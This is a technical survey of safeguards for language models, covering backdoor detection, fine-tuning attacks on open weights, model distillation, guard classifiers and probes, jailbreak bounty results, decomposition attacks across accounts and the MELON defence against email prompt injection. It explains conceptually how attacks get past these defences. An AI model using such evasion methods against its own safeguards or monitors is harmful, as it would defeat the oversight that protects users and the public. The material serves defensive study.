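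A less reliable backdoor may be harder to find. In one TrojAI round, four teams' detectors perfectly separated clean language models from backdoored ones whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with weaker triggers, results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker triggers made little difference to detection. A backdoor that works only occasionally may still be enough for an attacker who can send the trigger many times.

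Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. They also tested mainly fixed phrases, but a trigger can be a meaning, such as any sign that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers of this kind when they already knew what the backdoor did, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A partial answer may still help an investigator. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose safeguards fail when a request appears between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet*. Its method pointed to role-play in archaic language, but none of the prompts it suggested set off the backdoor.

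### Removing a backdoor

Retraining from scratch on clean data would remove a backdoor, but it takes as much computation as the original training and requires knowing which data are clean. Continuing to train the model on clean examples takes less computation, and it weakened the language-switching backdoor. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports better results from a specialised method that disturbs the model's internal signals during training and does not require knowing the trigger.

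Pruning deletes the parts of a network that seem to carry the backdoor, but the model may also need those parts for legitimate tasks. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that a trigger can make the model's internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one, a change defenders can look for. Reese and colleagues conclude that neither pruning nor fine-tuning can guarantee complete removal, so a developer who finds a backdoor in a downloaded model may do better to use another model.

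### When the attacker holds the weights

Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it on harmful answers until it stops refusing. The developer can't see this happen or withdraw the copies, so any safeguard has to be built into the weights and withstand fine-tuning.

One approach is to train the model against simulated tampering. TAR, for example, repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack and adjusts the model so that the attack makes less progress. Developers usually report how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands, where a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers on such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers found that the best defences withstand several hundred.

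Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. Five of the models were hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, including one trained with TAR. The researchers counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a test of general ability. Under those attacks, every model reached more than 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale of how fully it complies with harmful requests.

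An attacker may not need to fine-tune a model to bypass its safeguards. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports attacks that bypassed TAR and a similar safeguard, SEAM, with success rates from 16% to 96%, depending on the model and the test. The attacks suppressed the model's internal signal for refusal or supplied the beginning of a compliant answer. They worked because the harmful knowledge was still in the model.

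In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters, to keep the models from learning it. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list and let through the rest, which made up more than 90% of the total. The strict version of the filter discarded every flagged document. A milder version sent some of them to a classifier, which could keep harmless biology. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

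O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of material that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles undid circuit breakers but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

The figures of several hundred steps and 10,000 steps are not strictly comparable, because outsiders looking for weaknesses produced the lower one and the researchers who built the defence produced the higher one. O'Brien and colleagues also used test questions, which measure knowledge rather than the ability to cause harm. Still, relearning a subject plausibly takes more work than regaining access to knowledge the model already has.

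Filtering is less suited to harms that need no special knowledge. A model can learn to write scam letters from ordinary persuasive letters, and no developer can remove all of those from the training data. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. Adding circuit breakers helped against this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with dangerous information in the prompt.

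### Copying through queries and theft

Distillation is the form of model extraction in which the attacker trains a copy on the model's answers. *DistillGuard* (2026) cites researchers who instead used queries to recover one layer of commercial language models, but describes distillation as the more practical threat because it needs only standard tools.

Query limits make copying a model slower and more expensive. If a copier needs a million answers and each account can request 1,000 a day, the job takes 1,000 days with one account but ten days with 100. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) treats copying through multiple accounts as the modern form of the threat. Much stricter limits would hurt honest customers, because heavy legitimate use overlaps with copying in both volume and content, as *Caliber* (2026) points out. For the same reason, systems that look for unusual query patterns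 can raise suspicion but cannot reliably identify a copier.

A provider can also make each answer less useful for training a copy, for instance by having a classifier return only its chosen label instead of a probability for every label. *ADS-C* (2026) notes that completely uninformative answers would stop copying but make the service worthless. How well milder changes work depends on the attacker's resources. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) proposes stating how many queries and how many different prompts the attacker has, and compares research on these defences to research on adversarial examples before adaptive testing.

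Watermarking can reveal copying only after it has happened, so it is useful mainly as evidence in a dispute. The provider slightly favours certain word choices in its model's answers, too subtly for a reader to notice. A model trained on many of these answers may pick up the same bias, and the provider can test a suspected copy for it. A copier can try to weaken the watermark by rewording the answers before training, and the benchmark in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) includes attackers who transform responses.

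None of these measures stops someone from stealing the file of weights. Preventing theft takes ordinary security, such as encryption, access for as few people as possible and limits on how much data can leave the servers. Access logs only help to reveal theft. Reese and colleagues warn that insiders with legitimate access can steal weights more easily than outsiders. A thief can remove safeguards as freely as someone who downloads an open model, and query limits no longer apply.

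## Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

A guard classifier screens another model's inputs or outputs. Like a spam filter, it learns from labelled examples of what to block and what to let through. It runs on the provider's servers, so someone who has stolen or downloaded the other model's weights can run that model without it.

A guard classifier only has to produce a score, whereas refusal training has to balance caution against helpfulness within one model. The classifier's developer can retrain it without changing the guarded model. To succeed, an attacker has to get the guarded model to comply and the classifier to miss the attack.

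The best-documented guard classifiers come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) compared them with refusal training on a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break an early version of the classifiers. An attack counted as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards. About 16% of prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training, and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The rates were low even without safeguards, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers.

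### From written rules to a classifier

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that describe forbidden and permitted content. One constitution, on chemical weapons, forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. The permitted categories are essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

To turn the rules into training data, Sharma and colleagues used a language model without refusal training to write requests for every category, with harmful and harmless replies. They made more examples by translating and rewording these and applying known jailbreak techniques. Another program generated new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Contractors supplied ordinary harmless text. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

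Sharma and colleagues used these data to fine-tune two language models, one for inputs and one for outputs. After each token of a reply, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read a reply as the model writes it, but they keep any text that appeared before the stop. In one test, a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply, and the leak at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

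A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless conversations. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on wrongful refusals. For example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

Their prototype had no such limits. An estimated 183 active participants spent roughly 4,700 hours trying to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Nobody found a jailbreak that got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

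A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In a static test, it blocked over 95% of a collection of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. Anthropic has since said that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

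### Reading the reply together with the prompt

Two kinds of attack exploited the fact that one classifier saw only the prompt and the other only the reply. The first scattered a forbidden request through harmless material for the model to reassemble. The second had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that such disguises also make the model less capable. On a graduate-level science test, Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of questions correctly in normal use but only 32% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

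Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then reads each new piece of the reply together with the prompt. The existing input classifier could do this without special training. It used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers because a larger model also had to read the outputs.

### A cheap first stage

A cascade reduces the compute needed for screening by running a lightweight classifier on every exchange and a more compute-intensive one only on those that look suspicious. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it passes suspicious exchanges to the second instead of refusing them.

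In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the expensive classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average costs are

$$\underbrace{0.33}_{\text{first stage}} + \underbrace{0.10 \times 1}_{\text{second stage}} = 0.43.$$

The first stage accounts for about 77% of this total, so reducing the computation it needs would save far more than escalating fewer exchanges. A classifier that reuses calculations the guarded model has already made needs almost no extra computation.

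### Probes on the model's activations

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal representations, and converts it into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = w^{\top}\psi_t + b.$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations at token $t$ from all the layers, $w$ contains one learned weight for each activation, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

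A single alarm stops the whole reply, so one odd token can spoil a harmless answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores of the last $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

Suppose an answer about cleaning a swimming pool contains the name of a chemical that scores 8, while the 15 tokens around it score −4. Without averaging, the probe would give a probability of harm above 99.9% for that word. Averaging the 16 scores gives −3.25, which corresponds to about 4%. Harmful passages tend to score high over many tokens in a row, so averaging hardly lowers their scores. Averaging over too many tokens would dilute a short harmful passage, and the probe worked best with a window of about 16 tokens. In use, the window is replaced by a running average, which needs only one stored number.

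Training raises another difficulty, because each label describes a whole exchange. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only later diverge, one towards a weapon and one towards homework. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by

$$v_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_s \exp(\bar z_s/\tau)},$$

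where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Tokens that the probe considers harmless then count for little, so it can treat the shared beginning as harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm counts heavily.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the attack success rate against the best probe was about 1.4%, almost as low as against a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to miss different attacks. The test was again static, and the researchers tuned the weights given to each on the same exchanges, though equal weights did nearly as well.

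In the final system, a probe screens every exchange and escalates about 5.5% to the Haiku classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. Circuit breakers also rely on internal representations, and their earlier failure is a reason to be cautious about this claim. The published tests don't show whether it is correct, because the red-teamers attacked the complete system and not the probe alone.

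### How the four versions fared

Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to attack each version with eight CBRN questions. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack got more than five questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table adds 95% intervals for the rates, which assume that vulnerabilities follow a Poisson distribution, meaning that every query has the same small, independent chance of revealing one.

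| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
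| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the old pair's, but the intervals overlap almost completely. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The real uncertainty is greater, because one skilled participant can send thousands of related queries. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

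Pooling the three newer systems, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, strengthens the case for reading prompt and reply together. A gap this large in their favour would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. But the researchers also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards for the last two systems, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The bounty programme for the two-stage cascade had not produced one either, and the conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes that cascade as production-grade. Yet Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system received about a third as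 many queries as the cascade, so the absence of a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme is weaker evidence of robustness than the same result was for the cascade.

The savings in computation are better established. The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the original pair. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1% of what Claude Opus 4 uses.

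The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the earlier figure came from a different set-up and a sample of 5,000 conversations. The version of the old system that Cunningham and colleagues ran themselves refused 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

### Why small injection detectors did worse

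Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search often got past three other guard classifiers, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor. Their results differ from Anthropic's partly because their figures count scenarios while Anthropic's count queries, and attackers did find at least one high-risk vulnerability in each of Anthropic's four systems.

However, the search usually needed about a hundred queries or fewer, while Anthropic's red-teamers needed between 53,000 and 198,000 per vulnerability. The red-teamers also had a harder task, because they had to get six detailed answers out of a model, while the search only had to trigger one tool call.

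The narrower forbidden domain probably explains much of the rest. Few people need instructions for making nerve gas, and a classifier can usually recognise them whoever is asking. But an injected instruction may be an ordinary sentence, such as a request to forward a file, that is harmful only because a stranger wrote it. Even among weapons, covering a broader domain can lead to more refusals. With a broader CBRN constitution, Sharma and colleagues' improved method refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, several times the increase with chemical weapons alone.

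Robustness also rose consistently with size when Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data. But their fine-tuned classifiers, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, outperformed the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Sonnet was only instructed to act as a classifier. Training data evidently matter as well. The tiny probe's success is consistent with the benefit of size because the probe uses the activations of a much larger model.

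Account bans and query limits make attacks on commercial systems harder, but they probably do not explain the bounty results, since Anthropic had invited the participants to attack. Withholding information from the participants may explain more, because the search against the injection detectors could use the detectors' confidence scores.

Anthropic's classifiers may also have faced less thorough attacks. Participants in the first programme earned their reward once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to improve on it. Many of the best submissions exploited the grading, for instance by writing very long answers that mentioned enough of the expected terms. Experts with better tools, who put in more effort, broke the two-stage cascade. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks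 against the best-defended systems, including Constitutional Classifiers.

Less thorough attacks cannot explain the whole difference, because a search that used very few queries defeated the injection detectors. The evidence best supports the limited conclusion that a large, well-trained classifier can make attacks take much more effort in a domain where harmful text is recognisable by its content.

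### How developers have responded

AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI received the results before publication, developed countermeasures to the February attack, and are still testing them with AISI. It also gives reasons why ordinary criminals would struggle to copy the attack. A researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help, and the accounts used against OpenAI were exempt from the bans that repeated alarms would probably have triggered. AISI advises providers to look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because improving a classifier that judges each exchange separately may not be enough.

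Developers also search for jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and it says it reproduces, fixes and retests jailbreaks that others report. According to The Decoder, AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks in six hours, and OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not fully verify the final version. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic had AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, test several versions of its classifiers.

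Another response is to block more requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately blocks some requests it believes are harmless, as a safety margin. An attack that gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin much wider than before for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026 whose underlying abilities include finding and exploiting software flaws.

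Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model for almost three weeks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the severity of the bypass was disputed. Anthropic maintains that weaker models could do everything the bypass had unlocked. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts routine coding more often. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and Anthropic says that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

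### Who bears the cost of wrongful refusals

A classifier with a refusal rate of 0.05% blocks one query in 2,000. If one query in 100,000 were dangerous, it would block about 50 queries for every dangerous one it could catch, and nearly all of them would be harmless. These mistaken refusals affect scientists more than other users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

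Providers can reduce the harm of false alarms by sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, so that users still get an answer. Anthropic does this with Fable 5, which therefore performs much like the older Claude Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

Improving a classifier can restore access to harmless uses that it previously blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use it while work on the classifier continued. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. By August 2026, these changes had cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, with students and patients benefiting most. Requests about virology, toxicology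 and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research.

Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but the announcement doesn't include an attack success rate to compare with the 85%. Anthropic again chose a wide margin in cybersecurity for the later Fable 5.1. It reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5, a less capable model.

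Better training data cannot remove every wrongful refusal, because two people may send identical requests for different purposes. A penetration tester who has the owner's permission to break into a network may ask for exactly the same help as a criminal. Anthropic expects to block such work on Fable 5 until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic also considers how far it trusts the account.

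## Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection learns only from normal activity, whereas a guard classifier learns from examples of what it should block. In principle, anomaly detection can therefore catch an attack that nobody has seen before. However, an alarm only means that something is unusual, and someone still has to find out whether it is harmful.

Classifiers and anomaly detectors can examine the same material, but they differ in their training data. Anthropic's probes, which take a model's activations as input, are classifiers because they were trained on exchanges labelled harmful or harmless. If a detector were trained only on harmless exchanges and flagged activations unlike the ones those exchanges produced, it would be an anomaly detector.

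A detector can monitor single inputs, the activations they produce, the sequence of requests from one account, or the actions of an agent. For the email assistant, it might flag a message full of gibberish, an account that asks for a thousand summaries in an hour, or the assistant suddenly opening all its owner's tax files. Actions are closest to the harm, so a detector that monitors them does not depend on how the attacker worded the injection. However, it must raise the alarm before the action takes effect.

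### Measuring the distance from normal

Most anomaly detectors give each observation a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. One simple score is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$

Here $x$ is a list of measurements and $\mu$ is their average during normal activity. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. A departure from the average counts for less if that measurement normally varies a lot, and for more if it breaks the usual relationship between measurements.

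Suppose that the email assistant sends 20 messages and opens 40 files on an average day, with standard deviations of 5 and 10. Busy days raise both numbers, and the correlation $\rho$ between them is 0.8. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the distances from the two averages, counted in standard deviations, the formula becomes

$$D^2=\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

On a busy day the assistant sends 30 messages and opens 60 files. Both numbers are two standard deviations above average, which gives $D^2 = 1.6/0.36 \approx 4.4$ and a distance of about 2.1. On another day it opens 60 files but sends only 10 messages. Each number is again two standard deviations from its average, but $D^2 = 14.4/0.36 = 40$ and the distance is about 6.3. Opening many files while sending few messages is unusual for this assistant, and may mean that someone is making it search the owner's files.

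If the measurements followed a two-dimensional bell curve, a threshold of 3.72 would flag 0.1% of normal days. It would flag the second day in the example but not the first. Real activity usually includes more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so defenders do better to set the threshold from records of actual use. The same formula works on a model's activations, but $x$ may then contain thousands of numbers, so estimating $\Sigma$ takes many more normal examples.

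### Why most alarms are false

A false positive rate of 0.1% sounds low. Suppose that a provider screens a million requests, of which 100 are attacks, with a detector that catches 95% of attacks. It raises 95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95+1{,}000}\approx 8.7\%.$$

If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, analysts spend about 180 hours on alarms, including 16 on real attacks. Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%. When attacks are this rare, a detector's usefulness depends far more on its false positive rate than on how many attacks it catches.

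In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why years of research on learned anomaly detection had produced so few working systems for network security, while network operators relied on detectors that look for known attacks. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike them. Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in other areas where machine learning has succeeded. A bad product recommendation does little damage, but a false intrusion alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be disastrous.

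Normal network traffic also varies a great deal, so new but harmless patterns keep appearing. When one of them raises an alarm, the operator learns that the traffic is unusual but not what it means. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap, and advised researchers to aim at narrow, well-understood tasks. By that reasoning, an agent that only books meeting rooms is a better candidate for anomaly detection than a general assistant, whose normal behaviour changes with every request.

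### Adversarial images need not look unusual

Around 2017, several research groups found adversarial images too hard to classify correctly and tried to detect them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors. Three were second networks trained as classifiers on adversarial examples. Most of the others looked for statistical anomalies in the image or in the network's response to it.

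Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial images. Six did much worse than their designers had claimed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was present, because the attack was stronger than those in the original tests. One detector had caught 99% of images from simple attacks, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of images from the stronger attack and wrongly flagged 28% of normal images. They then gave the attacker full knowledge and defeated all ten by searching for small changes that would fool the classifier and the detector together. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

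Some of the detectors relied on quirks of the test images. One worked well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the edges of a normal MNIST image are blank and the attack had slightly altered them. An attacker can evade this detector by leaving the edges unchanged. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no such difference between adversarial and normal images.

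Another detector measured how close an image's internal representation was to those of training images in the same class, an idea similar to the Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-10, it scored 80% of the adversarial images as more normal than the originals they were made from. It did better on MNIST, where an attacker had to change images nearly twice as much to evade it, enough that people could begin to notice.

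### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to changes up to a distance $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust up to $\epsilon/2$, though the classifier would be far too slow to use. This limits how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector can reject an altered picture without classifying it.

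In this theorem, a detector is a classifier that can also answer "reject". Suppose that it is robust for a photograph $x$ of a horse. It labels $x$ correctly, and for every altered picture within $\epsilon$ it answers either "horse" or "reject". An attacker now changes $x$ into $\hat{x}$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. The new classifier has to name the animal, and proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns it. The label must be "horse", because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
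2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label. The search cannot fail, because $x$ itself is among these pictures.

Whichever accepted picture $x'$ the search finds, its distance from the original is

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon.$$

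The detector never gives a wrong label within this distance, so the answer is again "horse".

The proof assumes that the detector labels the unaltered picture correctly and withstands every change within $\epsilon$, including untested ones. It also assumes that the classifier has unlimited time to search and that $d$ is a true distance, meaning that going through a third point is never a shortcut. The usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not meet this last condition. The theorem also does not cover detectors of jailbreaks or hijacked agents, because there is usually no unaltered original to measure from.

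Robust detection may still be possible. Tramèr proposes using the theorem to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. He converted the claims for 14 published detectors into the classifiers they implied, and 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector, based on the Mahalanobis distance, had a claimed accuracy of at least 81% on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 20/255. This implies a classifier with at least 81% accuracy at 10/255, but the best existing classifier reached only 59%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, which probably explains the gap.

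One could object that existing classifiers are a poor standard for judging these detectors, because the implied classifier is so slow that nobody has tried to build one. Tramèr answers that researchers know of no way to gain robustness from a long search at the moment of classification, and that the limiting factor seems to be training data. Bartoldson and colleagues later found that more computation also helps, but they used it for training. Certified defences give Tramèr's view some support, because a weak attack cannot inflate their figures. The best certified detector he found was 37% accurate at 8/255, close to the 39% of a certified classifier at half that distance.

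### Watching an account's requests

Judging whole accounts instead of single requests can ease the base-rate problem. If an account sends 100 attack requests, the detector with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate will raise about 95 alarms. If false alarms occur at random, an innocent account that sends 100 requests has only a 0.015% chance of raising three or more. One or two in 10,000 such accounts would reach that threshold, so a provider could investigate every account that does. In practice, false alarms do not occur at random, and a toxicologist's ordinary questions may trigger the detector every day.

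Researchers first developed query monitoring mainly for image classifiers. An attacker who uses queries to search for an adversarial image usually submits many nearly identical images, so a defender can detect the search from their similarity even if each image looks harmless on its own.

A single request to a language model may contain nothing to detect. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes fraudsters who used language models at every stage of applying for remote jobs under false identities. Drafting a cover letter is harmless by itself, and the purpose becomes clear only from the whole series of requests. To measure the danger, the researchers wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models mostly refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, while an attacker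 who divided the questions into innocent-looking parts got 50.6% right.

Brown and colleagues propose a stateful defence, which records each user's requests and the replies to them, and judges them together. It detected this misuse better than checks on single requests did. Such a monitor is only partly an anomaly detector, because it looks for signs of a harmful purpose as well as unusual activity. It relies on the user keeping one account.

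*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the provider cannot tell which accounts belong together. It begins with an ideal defender who sees every request, knows exactly what each answer would enable, and has unlimited computing power. Even this defender cannot see who combines the answers afterwards. One attacker with three accounts could produce the same record of requests as three strangers, so no analysis of the record can tell them apart.

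The ideal defender can still stop a single attempt if innocent users who make the same requests return under recognisable accounts while the attacker uses new ones, because the defender can then identify the attacker by the new account. If innocent users also arrive under new accounts, any rule that stops the attacker blocks them too. Once the attacker can retry and learn from what the provider blocks, the defender loses the advantage even when innocent users have recognisable accounts.

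Sun and colleagues tested ten practical defences on 91 forbidden tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same kinds of help. Each defence could block at most 1% of these innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. These limits were not strict, since the second allows 5,000 wrongful blocks per million unrelated requests. All ten defences either exceeded the limits or failed to stop the attacks. On types of task that were new to the defences, attackers completed at least 99% of tasks on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

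These results apply to attackers who can obtain accounts that the provider cannot link to one another. Sun and colleagues conclude that a defence needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers. Monitoring should work better for a company's internal assistant, where every user has one verified account, than for a public chatbot.

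### Watching what an agent does

An agent's normal behaviour is hard to learn from past activity, because each user asks for different things. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a record of past activity by using the observation that a normal agent's actions depend on its user's request, while a hijacked agent's depend mainly on the planted text. A detector can therefore change the request and check whether the actions change.

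Suppose a user asks her assistant to answer Anna's email, and the mailbox also contains a stranger's message with an instruction to send a file to an outside address. Before each tool call, MELON runs the model a second time with everything the tools have returned so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as to summarise the content and follow any instructions in it. The reply to Anna appears only in the original run. If the original run also proposes sending the file to the outside address, the second run will probably propose the same, and MELON stops the agent when the two match.

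The two runs may reach the planted task at different times, because the original run may deal with Anna first. MELON therefore stores every tool call from the neutral runs and compares each new call in the original run with all the stored ones. It converts the calls into short descriptions, turns these into lists of numbers, and raises an alarm if the similarity between a new call and a stored one exceeds 0.8. For emails, it compares the recipients and ignores the text. A tool call that appears only in the neutral run does not raise an alarm, because many injections fail to divert the agent in the original run, and stopping it then would interrupt the user needlessly.

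On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate of four fixed attacks from 16.06% without a defence to 0.24%. It wrongly flagged nine of 97 ordinary tasks (9.28%), while a small classifier trained to spot injections wrongly flagged 61.86%. GPT-4o, when asked to look for malicious instructions, flagged none of the ordinary tasks but missed at least 21% of the injections.

If attacks are rare, a false positive rate of 9.28% means that almost every alarm is false. The rate in practice would depend on how often users make the kinds of request that MELON wrongly flags as attacks.

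Since the agent stops at every alarm, an attacker can also disrupt the agent by triggering the defence. Under the most effective of the four attacks, GPT-4o completed 54% of its users' tasks with no defence and 33% with MELON. MELON also has to run the agent twice. When Wang and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o mini, it took nearly twice the normal time and used more than twice the input tokens, although Zhu and colleagues had expected little delay because the two runs can go in parallel.

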